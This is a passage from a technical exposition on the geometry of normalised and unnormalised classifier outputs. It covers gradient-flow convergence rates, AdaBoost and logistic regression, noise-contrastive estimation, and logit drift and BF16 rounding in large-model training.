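where V is the variance of log(p_i(0)/q_i), with each class weighted by q_i. For the running target, V/2 is 0.25 from the uniform start and 1.88 from the confident wrong one. A bad start therefore raises the constant but does not lower the rate. In four simulations on a circle, with targets that had one or two peaks, the measured rates were all between 2.000 and 2.003.

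On the cone, log(m_i/q_i) shrinks by a factor of exactly e^(−t), so the same formula holds with the mean square of log(m_i(0)/q_i) in place of its variance. From the uniform start with mass 1, the constant rises from 0.25 to 0.29 because the flow temporarily loses mass.

### Losses that ignore the mass

Softmax cross-entropy, written in terms of positive scores m_i with total M, is −Σ q_i log(m_i/M), so it depends only on the proportions m_i/M. For any loss with this property, the proportions follow the same paths under every metric in Lebanon's family as they do on the simplex.

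**Proposition.** Suppose a loss is a sum over inputs and depends only on the proportions within each row of the table of scores. Then, under any metric in Lebanon's family, its gradient flow keeps every row total constant, and the proportions in each row follow the same path as on the simplex.

To prove it, write each score as m_ab = M_a p_ab. As for a single input, the sum Σ_b (dm_ab)²/m_ab splits into (dM_a)²/M_a and M_a Σ_b (dp_ab)²/p_ab. The squared length of a step then has one part that contains only changes in row totals, and another equal to

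M C(M) Σ_a M_a Σ_b (dp_ab)²/p_ab

The metric has no cross terms, so changing a row total is at right angles to changing any proportions. Changing a row total also leaves the loss unchanged, so it would only lengthen a step, and the steepest step leaves it out. The row totals, and hence M, therefore stay constant. The metric on the proportions in row a is then the Fisher metric multiplied by the constant M C(M) M_a, and multiplying a metric by a constant changes the speed of a gradient flow but not its path.

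The proposition requires the loss to be a sum over inputs because rows with different totals move at different speeds. If the loss coupled the predictions for two images, this difference in speed could change both paths.

For one image and the plain cone metric, the flow is dp/dt = (q − p)/M, with the mass M fixed at its starting value. The rate is therefore 2/M(0), which is 1 for a starting mass of 2 and 0.15 for the chicken image's starting mass of 13.09. Unlike the delay under the extended KL divergence, this slowdown is permanent, because the loss does not move the mass towards 1.

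The table compares the flows in the plain cone metric. Z(t) is the total of the reverse flow when it starts with mass 1.

| Loss | dm_i/dt | Mass at time t | Prediction at t = 1 from mass 1 | Prediction at t = 1 from mass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | q_i − p_i | M(0) | (0.565, 0.249, 0.186) | (0.478, 0.281, 0.242) |
| Extended KL | q_i − m_i | 1 + (M(0) − 1)e^(−t) | (0.565, 0.249, 0.186) | (0.503, 0.272, 0.226) |
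| Cross-entropy, no mass term | q_i | M(0) + t | (0.517, 0.267, 0.217) | (0.456, 0.289, 0.256) |
| Reverse extended KL | −m_i log(m_i/q_i) | M(0)^(e^(−t)) · Z(t) | (0.573, 0.260, 0.167) | (0.573, 0.260, 0.167) |

The first three losses move the prediction along one straight line and differ only in how the mass sets the speed.

### Ordinary descent on the logits

Ordinary gradient flow on the logits converges more slowly than the natural gradient, with or without a softmax. With softmax and cross-entropy, the flow is dz/dt = q − p, and the curvatures at the target are the eigenvalues of diag(q) − qqᵀ. One eigenvalue is zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves p unchanged. The other two are 0.126 and 0.334 in the running example, so the slowest part of the loss decays at a rate of 2 × 0.126 ≈ 0.25. Without softmax, the extended KL divergence gives dz_i/dt = q_i − m_i. The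 curvatures at the target are the target probabilities, so the slowest rate is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The natural gradient has a rate of 2 in both cases.

Rare classes cause the slowness. In terms of the scores, the flow without softmax is

dm_i/dt = m_i (q_i − m_i)

which is the logistic equation from population biology, with q_i as both the growth rate and the final size. A class with a target probability of 0.001 needs thousands of units of time to settle. Softmax does not help much, because a standard result on eigenvalues puts the smallest non-zero curvature of diag(q) − qqᵀ between the two smallest target probabilities. It follows that normalisation never lowers the slowest rate, but with two or more very rare classes it barely raises it.

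The convergence rate of ordinary gradient descent depends on whether and how the common shift in the logits is fixed, even though the same predictions can be written each way. The natural gradient does not have this dependence. Datar and Ay's log-odds flow is ordinary descent with the last logit fixed at zero. Its rate for this target was 0.086, about a third of the rate when all three logits can move. Fixing the first logit instead would give 0.17.

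Normalisation helps more with finite steps. With the best fixed step size for each loss, gradient descent eventually multiplies the loss by 0.21 at each step with softmax and by 0.56 without it. This is because softmax removes the shift direction, and the two remaining curvatures are closer together than the three target probabilities are.

### One-hot labels

The rate of 2 requires every q_i to be positive, which excludes the one-hot labels that most classifiers train on. If the label is (0, 1, 0), the natural gradient flow on the simplex multiplies each wrong probability by e^(−t), so the gap between the correct logit and a wrong one grows like t. When p_2 is near 1, the loss −log p_2 is close to 1 − p_2, so it decays at rate 1. The loss is proportional to the error rather than its square because the target is on the boundary of the simplex.

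Ordinary descent on the logits is much slower. From a uniform start with three classes, the two wrong logits stay equal, and the gap g between them and the correct one satisfies

e^g + 2g = 3t + 1

For large t, g is therefore about log(3t) and the loss is about 2/(3t). The correct class reaches a probability of 99% at t = 69 and 99.9% at t = 671, whereas under the natural gradient flow it reaches them at t = 4.2 and t = 6.5. A different unit of time would change these figures but could not turn logarithmic growth into linear growth.

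Removing the softmax and using the extended KL divergence changes little. Under the natural gradient, the wrong scores shrink like e^(−t) and the correct score approaches 1, so the logit gap again grows like t. Under ordinary gradient descent from logits of zero, the correct score stays at 1 and each wrong score is 1/(1 + t). The logit gap then grows like log t, and the loss is about 2/t, three times the loss with softmax.

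Without the mass term, the order reverses, and ordinary descent separates the correct logit from the wrong ones faster than the natural gradient does. The natural gradient raises the correct score at a constant speed and leaves the wrong scores unchanged, so the gap between the logits grows like log t. Ordinary descent raises the correct logit at a constant speed, so the gap grows like t. Its drift towards certainty was a fault with the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but is correct for a one-hot label, which puts all the probability on one class.

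### Bounds that hold from every start

A convergence rate that holds only eventually does not rule out a long delay at the start. To exclude this delay, theorists look for a positive constant c such that the squared length of the gradient is at least c times the loss everywhere. This condition is called gradient dominance, or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Along a gradient flow, the loss falls at a speed equal to the squared length of the gradient, so gradient dominance implies that the loss at time t is at most e^(−ct) times its starting value.

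For D⁺(q||m), c is 1, and Zhu derives the bound e^(−t). The bound also follows from convexity. The loss is convex in m, and m(t) moves in a straight line to the target, with a fraction e^(−t) of the distance remaining at time t, so the loss is at most e^(−t) times its starting value. This argument holds for any starting mass. The loss eventually decays at rate 2, faster than this bound, but e^(−2t) fails as a general bound. In the running example, the loss falls from 0.297 to 0.0440 at t = 1, which is above e^(−2) × 0.297 = 0.0402.

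Zhu also shows that a different geometry can produce the same flow. If the maximum mean discrepancy, a weighted form of squared distance, supplies both the loss and the metric, the flow is again dm/dt = q − m. A straight path to the target is therefore not evidence that the Fisher metric produced it.

Mielke and Zhu call the flows on the cone Hellinger flows and those on the simplex spherical Hellinger flows. They prove that an α-divergence satisfies gradient dominance on the whole cone if and only if α ≤ 0, and that the constant is then 2/(1 − α). (They number the family by p = (1 + α)/2, so their threshold is ½.) The square-root coordinates a_i = 2√m_i make the threshold easy to understand. The cone is flat in these coordinates, so ordinary second derivatives describe the curvature of a loss along shortest paths:

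- for the extended KL divergence (α = −1), the second derivative with respect to a_i is ½ + q_i/(2m_i), which is always above ½;
- for α = 0, it is exactly 1;
- for the reverse divergence (α = 1), it is 1 + ½ log(m_i/q_i), which is negative when a score is below e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its target.

If the second derivative is at least k everywhere, gradient dominance holds with c = 2k, which gives c = 1 and c = 2 in the first two cases. The reverse divergence has no such guarantee, and Mielke and Zhu give a simple counterexample in which m = rq for a small number r. At r = 0.001 the loss is 0.992 but the squared length of the gradient is only 0.048, and as r approaches zero the loss approaches 1 while the gradient vanishes. A score of exactly zero would never grow, and although exponentiated logits cannot be zero, very small scores start slowly. A score that begins at one millionth and has a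 target of 0.1 takes 2.8 units of time to reach half its target, compared with 0.7 under the extended KL divergence.

Carrillo, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow* that the reverse KL divergence fails gradient dominance on probability distributions too, so restoring normalisation does not remove the problem. Near a wrong corner of the simplex, at (0.000001, 0.000001, 0.999998), the loss for the running target is 2.30, but it falls at only 0.0005 per unit of time. They also prove that the divergence is not geodesically convex, meaning that along some shortest paths it rises above the straight line between its endpoint values.

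For densities on continuous space, both properties fail arbitrarily close to the target, because a density can be far too small in a region that contributes almost nothing to the divergence. This cannot happen with finitely many classes and positive targets, because every ratio p_i/q_i is close to 1 when the divergence is small enough. Carrillo and colleagues note that the loss curves upwards wherever these ratios all lie between 1/e and e.

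The reverse flow nevertheless converges exponentially from every positive start, if one measures its progress with the other divergence. Along the flow of D⁺(m||q),

d/dt D⁺(q||m) = −Σ (m_i − q_i) log(m_i/q_i) = −D⁺(q||m) − D⁺(m||q)

so D⁺(q||m) is at most e^(−t) times its starting value. Carrillo and colleagues prove the simplex version, which they call dual gradient dominance. The calculation on the cone is the same and does not use normalisation.

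At α = 0, normalisation weakens the convergence guarantee. The loss is half the squared straight-line distance in the coordinates a_i, so on the cone the flow runs straight to the target and the loss is exactly e^(−2t) times its starting value. On the simplex, the flow must stay on the sphere. If θ is the angle between the prediction and the target as seen from the centre, the squared length of the gradient is (1 + cos θ) times the loss. This factor is close to 2 near the target but approaches 1 when the two distributions hardly overlap, so the guaranteed constant is 1, compared with 2 on the cone. For α ≤ −1/3, which includes the extended KL divergence, Mielke and Zhu obtain the same constant with and without normalisation.

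## AdaBoost and noise-contrastive estimation as learning without normalisation

The flows in the previous section let outputs move freely, but real training does not. Two established methods offer more practical evidence. AdaBoost trains classifiers whose scores need not sum to one, and noise-contrastive estimation trains models whose partition function is impractical to compute.

### AdaBoost and logistic regression as one problem

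AdaBoost adds up many weak classifiers, such as rules that check whether one measurement exceeds a threshold. Let f_j(x, y) be the support that weak classifier j gives to label y on input x. The combined score of a label is s_y = Σ_j λ_j f_j(x, y), and training chooses the coefficients λ_j. On an example with true label k, AdaBoost's exponential loss is

Σ_{y≠k} exp(s_y − s_k)

Logistic regression with the same scores minimises the cross-entropy, which is log(1 + Σ_{y≠k} exp(s_y − s_k)).

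Lebanon and Lafferty (2001), in *Boosting and Maximum Likelihood for Exponential Models*, derive both losses from one problem. They assume that no input appears with two different labels, and they assign a positive number m(y|x) to every label of every training input. Among all such tables, they look for the one with the smallest extended KL divergence D⁺(m||1) from a table filled with ones, subject to one constraint for each weak classifier:

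Σ_x Σ_y m(y|x) (f_j(x, y) − f_j(x, k)) = 0

where k is the true label of x. Under the weights m, the wrong labels that classifier j prefers to the true one must balance the wrong labels that it ranks below the true one.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ_j to each constraint. Each entry contributes m log m − m + 1 to the divergence, and the derivative of this is log m. Setting the total derivative to zero gives log m(y|x) = s_y − s_k, so

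m(y|x) = exp(s_y − s_k)

Substituting this back leaves Σ (1 − m), which we maximise over the multipliers. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the masses M_x = Σ_y exp(s_y − s_k). The true label contributes 1 to each mass, and the other labels contribute the exponential loss.

If each row of the table must also sum to one, the extra multiplier for each row divides its entries by M_x, which turns them into softmax probabilities. The same substitution then leaves −Σ_x log M_x plus a constant, so the multipliers minimise Σ_x log M_x, which is the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. AdaBoost instead minimises the total mass, Σ_x M_x. For the chicken image, m is (0.30, 1, 0.15) and the mass is 1.45, so the exponential loss is 0.45 and the cross-entropy is log 1.45, or 0.37.

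This mass differs from Σ exp(z_i), the mass of a classifier's positive scores. It depends only on the differences between each label's score and the true label's score, so it can't be computed for a new image, whose true label is unknown. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves it unchanged, so that shift is as redundant in AdaBoost as it is under softmax, even though AdaBoost removes the normalisation constraint.

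### Four images and one weak classifier

Suppose there are two labels and a single weak classifier, which is right on three training images and wrong on one. It gives support ½ to the label it chooses and −½ to the other. The exponential loss is then 3e^(−λ) + e^λ, which is smallest when e^(2λ) = 3. The logistic loss, 3 log(1 + e^(−λ)) + log(1 + e^λ), is smallest when e^λ = 3.

| | AdaBoost | Logistic regression |
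|---|---|---|
| Coefficient λ | 0.549 | 1.099 |
| Wrong label's entry, three images classified correctly | 0.577 | 0.25 |
| Wrong label's entry, misclassified image | 1.732 | 0.75 |
| Mass of each image's row | 1.577 or 2.732 | 1 |
| Average divergence from the table of ones | 0.134 | 0.438 |

Both solutions satisfy the constraint, since 3 × 0.577 = 1.732 and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Under these weights, the weak classifier does no better than chance.

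Lebanon and Lafferty prove that the logistic solution is the projection of the AdaBoost solution onto the normalised tables that satisfy the constraints. Here the divergence from the logistic solution to the AdaBoost solution is 0.304, and the Pythagorean theorem for dually flat spaces gives 0.304 + 0.134 = 0.438. The geometry of the cone therefore describes exactly how normalisation changes the solution.

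It does not describe how AdaBoost reaches its solution. AdaBoost usually adjusts one coefficient at a time instead of following a gradient flow, and its loss does not have the form A(z) − q·z that the straight-line theorem requires. The loss also does not define a single metric for all labels, because its second derivatives depend on the label. On the chicken image, the second derivatives with respect to the three logits are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 if the label is "chicken", but 2.01, 6.69 and 8.70 if it is "dog".

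The extended KL divergence between nearby tables is approximately half their squared distance in the cone metric, so Lebanon later interpreted both methods as searches for a table close to the reference table. In the four-image example, the approximation gives 0.136 for AdaBoost, and the exact value is 0.134. The approximation gets worse as successful training shrinks the entries for wrong labels. For an entry of 0.01, the divergence from 1 is 0.94, but half the squared distance is 1.62.

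### Experiments with and without the constraint

Lebanon and Lafferty tested the theory on small public datasets, using 10 to 100 features built from simple threshold rules. After training AdaBoost, they divided its scores by their totals and compared the resulting probabilities with those from maximum likelihood. On the Sonar dataset, the two models became more alike as the number of features grew and the fit to the training data improved. The theory predicts this because a nearly perfect fit makes the wrong labels' scores tiny and leaves every total close to 1. The models no longer agreed when the data did not determine the coefficients uniquely.

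Maximum likelihood necessarily gave the training data a higher likelihood, but AdaBoost did better on held-out data. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. Lebanon and Lafferty suggest that AdaBoost, having fewer constraints, stays closer to the uniform table and makes less concentrated predictions. The four-image example fits this explanation. Dividing AdaBoost's entries by their totals gives the weak classifier's chosen label a probability of 63%, compared with 75% under logistic regression. Less concentrated predictions help when a model has overfitted, but ordinary regularisation also helps in that case.

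They also derived a regularised AdaBoost by relaxing the constraints and penalising violations quadratically, which adds a multiple of each λ_j² to the loss. The same penalty in logistic regression corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients. On eight datasets with 10 features each, regularisation raised the average test log-likelihood on six and left it unchanged to two decimal places on the other two. It lowered the error rate on five. The error rate fell most on the Iris dataset, from 21% to 9%, partly because the unregularised version had to omit about four of the ten features, whose coefficients would have grown without limit.

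### What normalisation buys

Normalisation limits the influence of a mislabelled example. If the classifier scores another label higher than the recorded one by v, the slope of AdaBoost's loss in v is e^v. For two classes, the slope of the logistic loss is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which never exceeds 1. A mislabelled example with v = 5 therefore has 148 times the influence of an example with v = 0 in AdaBoost, but only about twice the influence in logistic regression.

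An unnormalised method can have this protection too. *Information Geometry of U-Boost and Bregman Divergence* (Murata, Takenouchi and colleagues, 2004) replaces the exponential with a general convex function U and works with finite measures over the labels. It proposes one version that restricts these measures to probabilities and one that does not. It also finds that successive classifiers form right triangles with the initial one under the Bregman divergence of U. If U(v) = log(1 + e^v), the loss Σ_{y≠k} U(s_y − s_k) has a slope of at most 1 for each wrong label, and with two classes it is the logistic loss. The protection therefore comes from how slowly the loss grows, and normalisation is one way to obtain it.

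Calibration needs more care. Suppose that an input has the label probabilities q, and that the scores can take any values. The average exponential loss, plus 1, is

(Σ_y exp(s_y)) (Σ_k q_k exp(−s_k))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when exp(s_y) is proportional to √q_y. For the running target, q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), applying softmax to the scores gives (0.523, 0.279, 0.198), which is closer to uniform than q. Doubling every s_y before applying softmax recovers q. Class probabilities can therefore be recovered without a normalisation constraint in training, but this requires the right conversion and a sufficiently flexible model.

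### Energy-based models and their Fisher matrix

Energy-based models give each outcome x a score ψ(x) and a probability exp(ψ(x))/Z. The partition function Z is usually intractable. *Parameter Estimation for Unnormalized Discrete Models via Empirically Localized Deformed Bregman Divergence* (Takenouchi, 2026) considers Boltzmann machines, whose scores depend on combinations of variables that each equal 1 or −1.

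An example with two switches shows what training has to compute. Let ψ = θx_1x_2, so Z = 2e^θ + 2e^(−θ), and suppose the switches agree in 80% of the data. The average of x_1x_2 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the data and tanh θ under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference, 0.6 − tanh θ, which is zero at θ = 0.693. The Fisher information is the variance of x_1x_2 under the model, 1 − tanh²θ, which is 0.64 at the solution.

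With more parameters, the Fisher matrix is the covariance, under the model, of the derivatives of ψ. Data cannot replace model samples when estimating this matrix, because the data and model distributions differ until training has succeeded. Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut for estimating the gradient, runs a short random simulation from each data point. Takenouchi notes that this method lacks strong guarantees of finding the right parameters, because the short simulations need not reach the model's distribution.

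### Learning the normaliser as a parameter

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed training a model to distinguish data from artificial noise. The full theory is in Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*. They write the model as log m(x) = ψ(x) + c, where c is a free parameter that should end up at −log Z. Maximum likelihood cannot learn c because raising c increases the likelihood without limit, which is the same problem that cross-entropy has without a mass term.

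Let p be the data distribution, n a known noise distribution and ν the number of noise samples per data point. If m were the data distribution, the probability that a given x came from the data would be

h(x) = m(x)/(m(x) + νn(x))

Training maximises the log-likelihood of the correct answers, "data" or "noise". With unlimited data, this objective is Σ p log h + ν Σ n log(1 − h). Its derivative with respect to log m(x) is

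[νn(x)/(m(x) + νn(x))] · (p(x) − m(x))

The factor in square brackets is positive wherever the noise probability is positive, so the derivative is zero everywhere only if m = p. The model then sums to one without a constraint requiring it. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that this is the only extremum if the noise covers every outcome that occurs in the data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the finite-data estimates of c and the other parameters converge to the correct values as the sample grows, provided the model contains the true distribution.

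In the two-switch example, the method has to make e^(θ+c) equal 0.4 for each of the two states in which the switches agree, and e^(−θ+c) equal 0.1 for each of the other two. This gives θ = 0.693 and c = −1.609, which equals −log Z, since Z = 5.

As ν grows, the factor in square brackets in the derivative approaches 1 and leaves p − m, which is the descent direction in log m for the extended KL divergence D⁺(p||m). Noise-contrastive estimation therefore approximately minimises that divergence on the cone, without summing over all outcomes. At the optimum, its local metric is the cone metric with each outcome's term multiplied by νn/(p + νn). For finite ν, this metric depends on the noise as well as the model, so it lies outside Campbell's family.

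Gutmann's *NCE and its Generalizations* includes a plot for a bell curve whose precision (the inverse of its variance) and scale are both unknown. The normalised models form a curve in the plane of these two parameters, and the optimiser searches the whole plane. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used a conjugate gradient method in their simulation with a five-dimensional bell curve. The cone explains why such training ends at the right total, but it does not predict the path the optimiser takes.

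Learning c need not reduce accuracy. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's covariance matrix shows that, for large ν, the other parameters have exactly the same variance as under maximum likelihood. The variance is higher when ν is finite. In the two-switch example with uniform noise, the variance of θ is 64% higher than under maximum likelihood at ν = 1 and 6% higher at ν = 10. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, since the model learns little from noise that is too easy to recognise. If the noise has exactly the data's distribution, the variance is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, or twice as high at ν = 1, so uniform noise is slightly better in the two-switch example.

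The same argument applies to a classifier, one input at a time. If its scores z_y can take any values, training it to distinguish true labels from random ones makes exp(z_y) sum to one over the labels for every input. A user could then compute the probability of one label without computing the other labels' scores. With a limited model, the sums would be only approximately one.

### Losses that ignore mass

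For continuous outcomes, score matching avoids Z by fitting the derivative of log m(x) with respect to x, which does not change when a constant is added to log m. For switches, the counterpart compares each state's probability with those of its neighbours. In the two-switch example, flipping one switch of an agreeing state divides the model's probability by e^(2θ) and the data's by 0.4/0.1 = 4. Matching the two gives θ = ½ log 4 = 0.693 without summing over states.

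This works only if the comparisons connect all the states. If we flip only the second switch, we never compare states with x_1 = 1 to states with x_1 = −1, and the model could assign any total probability to each group. Kanamori and Takenouchi (2016), in *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces*, show that the structure of the neighbourhoods determines whether such methods find the right distribution, and also apply the methods to classification.

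A divergence can also ignore mass directly. A simple example is minus the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between two vectors of scores:

½ log Σ p_i² + ½ log Σ m_i² − log Σ p_i m_i

Doubling m adds log 2 to the second term and subtracts log 2 from the third, so the divergence does not change. It therefore compares rays of the cone, and the scores (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) are both 0.241 from the running target. But scale invariance alone does not remove the computational problem, because Σ m_i² has as many terms as Z.

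*Empirical Localization of Homogeneous Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Takenouchi and Kanamori, 2015) combines a scale-invariant divergence with a mixture of the model m and the observed frequencies p̃. The mixture is p̃^α m^(1−α) divided by its total, and this division cancels Z. The total has at most one term per data point, because the mixture is zero for every outcome absent from the data. In small experiments, the method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood and needed much less computation. *Statistical Inference with Unnormalized Discrete Models and Localized Homogeneous Divergences* (Takenouchi and Kanamori, 2017) develops the approach further.

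Takenouchi's 2026 paper minimises a more general Bregman divergence between two such mixtures, with different values of α. Both mixtures lie on the line from the data to the model that is straight in log-probabilities, and they coincide if the model is correct. The divergence uses a convex function U and an increasing function f, and the method is as accurate as maximum likelihood for large samples if

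U″(f(z)) f′(z)² z = 1

For small changes, the divergence is ½ Σ U″(f(z)) f′(z)² (dz)², so the condition requires this to equal half the squared Fisher length. The Fisher metric is therefore sufficient for full accuracy, even though training never computes Z. Other choices lose some accuracy but limit the influence of outliers.

The method depends on outcomes that repeat. If every observed image is different, all the observed frequencies are equal. A model that gives every image the same score then makes the two mixtures identical, so the divergence is zero even though the model has learned nothing. The accuracy result assumes enough data to estimate the frequencies, which is realistic for a few switches but not for 784 pixels.

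### When the target's normaliser is unknown

In sampling problems, the unknown constant is in the target. A statistician may have a formula for cq, where q is a probability distribution and c is unknown, and want a normalised distribution p to flow towards q. If the loss is D(p||q), replacing q with cq only subtracts the constant log c from the loss, so the flow does not change.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* that no other f-divergence has this property, apart from constant multiples. They consider the version of the losses Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i) for smooth positive densities, with f continuously differentiable and f(1) = 0. They require that scaling the target by c changes the loss by an amount independent of p, for every c and every target.

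With finitely many outcomes, the derivative of the loss with respect to p_i is f′(p_i/q_i). Scaling the target by c changes this derivative to f′(p_i/(cq_i)). Steps on the simplex sum to zero, so the flow stays the same only if the derivative changes by the same amount for every outcome. The ratios p_i/q_i can take any values above and below 1, so f′(s/c) − f′(s) must depend only on c. The only continuous solutions are f′(s) = a log s + b, which give multiples of the KL divergence.

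Crucinio (2025), in *A note on the unique properties of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for sampling*, proves the same uniqueness for Bregman divergences with one term per outcome. With squared distance, by contrast, scaling the running target by ½ moves the closest probability vector from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.517, 0.267, 0.217).

The theorem is less restrictive than it may seem, because for several other f-divergences scaling the target changes only the speed of the gradient flow, not its path. Scaling the target q by c multiplies the gradient of D(q||p) by c and that of the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, by 1/c. *Bridging the Gap Between Variational Inference and Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2023) makes this point for all α-divergences and absorbs the factor into the learning rate. Crucinio identifies the f-divergences whose minimiser is unaffected by this scaling, but warns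 that their flows are hard to implement without further approximations. The kernel Stein discrepancy, which is not an f-divergence, avoids the constant because it uses only the slope of the target's logarithm, as score matching does.

These uniqueness results assume that p keeps a total of one. On the cone, scaling the target changes D⁺(m||q) by −M log c plus a constant, which depends on the mass M. The natural gradient flow becomes

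d(log m_i)/dt = −log(m_i/q_i) + log c

The extra term is the same for every outcome, so the proportions follow the same path as before, while the mass converges to the unknown constant c.

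## What the common shift of logits does in large-model training

Adding a constant to every logit changes the mass of the scores but not the probabilities, so on the simplex view it is harmless. Training a large language model is a severe test of that claim because each prediction involves tens of thousands of logits, training takes many thousands of steps, and much of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Some training runs have failed after their logits drifted far from zero.

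### Why the loss is flat along the shift

The last layer of a language model holds one vector e_i for each token i, called its output embedding. The token's logit is the dot product e_i · h, where h is the final hidden state. Averaging over all V tokens in the vocabulary gives

mean logit = μ · h

where μ is the mean output embedding. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this identity to connect drifting logits with drifting embeddings. The mean logit is a convenient measure of the common shift, since adding c to every logit raises the mean by exactly c.

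The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is p − y. Its entries sum to zero, so the loss has zero slope along the common shift, the direction that has zero length under the Fisher matrix. The gradient with respect to an output embedding e_i is (p_i − y_i)h, and these gradients also sum to zero over the vocabulary. A plain gradient step on the output embeddings therefore does not change their mean μ.

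The shift doesn't affect the rest of the network either. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is Σ (p_i − y_i)e_i. If we subtract μ from every embedding, the gradient changes by −μ Σ (p_i − y_i), which is zero. So in exact arithmetic, two networks that differ only in μ make the same predictions and receive the same gradients. The exceptions are weight decay, which shrinks the embeddings by an amount that depends on their size, and some models that use the same vectors for input and output, where changing μ also changes the input.

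### How the shift moves anyway

A zero slope means the loss does not push the logits along the shift, but they can still move that way as a side effect of other changes. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, h = 1, and the output embeddings are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, which gives the logits of the chicken image. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −0.445, so a descent step with learning rate 0.1 raises h to 1.045. All three logits grow by 4.5%, and their mean rises from 1.17 to 1.22. Whenever μ is not zero, most changes in the hidden state move the mean logit.

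Adam moves μ itself because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In the same example, the gradients for the three output embeddings are (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its size, so every embedding moves by the learning rate η. The chicken's embedding moves up and the other two move down, so the mean falls by η/3. With 50,000 tokens and one correct token, the mean would fall by almost η.

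Later steps use running averages, but the imbalance remains. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) finds that the average squared gradient of a token's embedding is proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of this average, which enlarges the updates for rare tokens relative to those for common ones, so the updates no longer sum to zero. Coupled Adam uses the same average for all tokens, which makes the updates sum to zero again.

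Rounding can also give the computed gradient a component along the shift. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits (9, −9, −9) with the first class correct. The true gradient is about (−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸. Standard 32-bit code rounds the first probability to exactly 1, so it returns 0 for the first entry of the gradient. The other two entries stay nonzero because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. Descent then lowers the two wrong logits without raising the correct one. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, this already happens once the correct class has a probability of about 99.6%.

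Such tiny gradients matter because Adam divides by their recent size. In one of Barron and colleagues' tests, a small network learning modular arithmetic without weight decay had reached 61% accuracy on unseen problems when the rounding error began. A loss spike then cut its accuracy to 23%. With a formula that computes the first entry as minus the sum of the others, accuracy kept rising to 85%. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) found that the corrected softmax still gives an invalid gradient for logits as extreme as 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, and fixed that case too.

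### What rounding does to shifted logits

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so its values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. The table shows the result of adding a constant to the logits of the chicken image, rounding them to BF16 and then computing softmax exactly.

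| Constant added | Logits after rounding | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 2.203, 0.301) | (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) |
| 100 | (101, 102, 100.5) | (0.23, 0.63, 0.14) |
| 1,000 | (1000, 1004, 1000) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) |
| 1,100 | (1104, 1104, 1104) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

Rounding can make the prediction too confident or erase it. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating to prevent overflow. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that this subtraction comes too late to recover differences between logits that rounding has already removed.

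Shifts of this size occur in real models. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the shift as the mean logit in several published language models on Wikipedia text. Its absolute value exceeded 264 for 1% of GPT-2's predictions and 757 for 1% of Pythia-160M's. Near these values, BF16 numbers are 2 and 4 apart, respectively. Larger models do not necessarily have larger shifts, since the corresponding figures for GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B were only 8.5 and 2.7. Subtracting the shift did not change the accuracy of GPT-2's predictions, as expected from the algebra when the arithmetic is precise enough.

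### Logit divergence in training runs

The developers of PaLM, a Google language model, described the problem in 2022 as output logits diverging from the log-probabilities, and added a penalty called z-loss to keep the two close. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the logits became very negative towards the end of training. Without weight decay, the instability appeared at every model size tested, and z-loss removed it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

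These experiments showed that controlling the logits helps, but not why a shift that leaves the predictions unchanged would do damage. Chen and colleagues tested whether rounding was the cause. They studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then steadily worsens and never recovers. They trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the last layer. The mixed setting stores this layer's weights in 32 bits but multiplies in BF16, while the full BF16 setting also stores the weights and the optimiser's averages in BF16. The table shows how many runs out of five failed.

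| Peak learning rate | 32-bit | Mixed | Full BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not run | not run | 0 |
| 0.003 | not run | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | not run | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed. This is good evidence for the simplex view, because it shows that the logits can drift without making training fail. In the BF16 runs, Chen and colleagues recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden states, and the difference between the BF16 and 32-bit logits rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. This error was larger relative to the spread of the logits when the mean logit was large compared with that spread.

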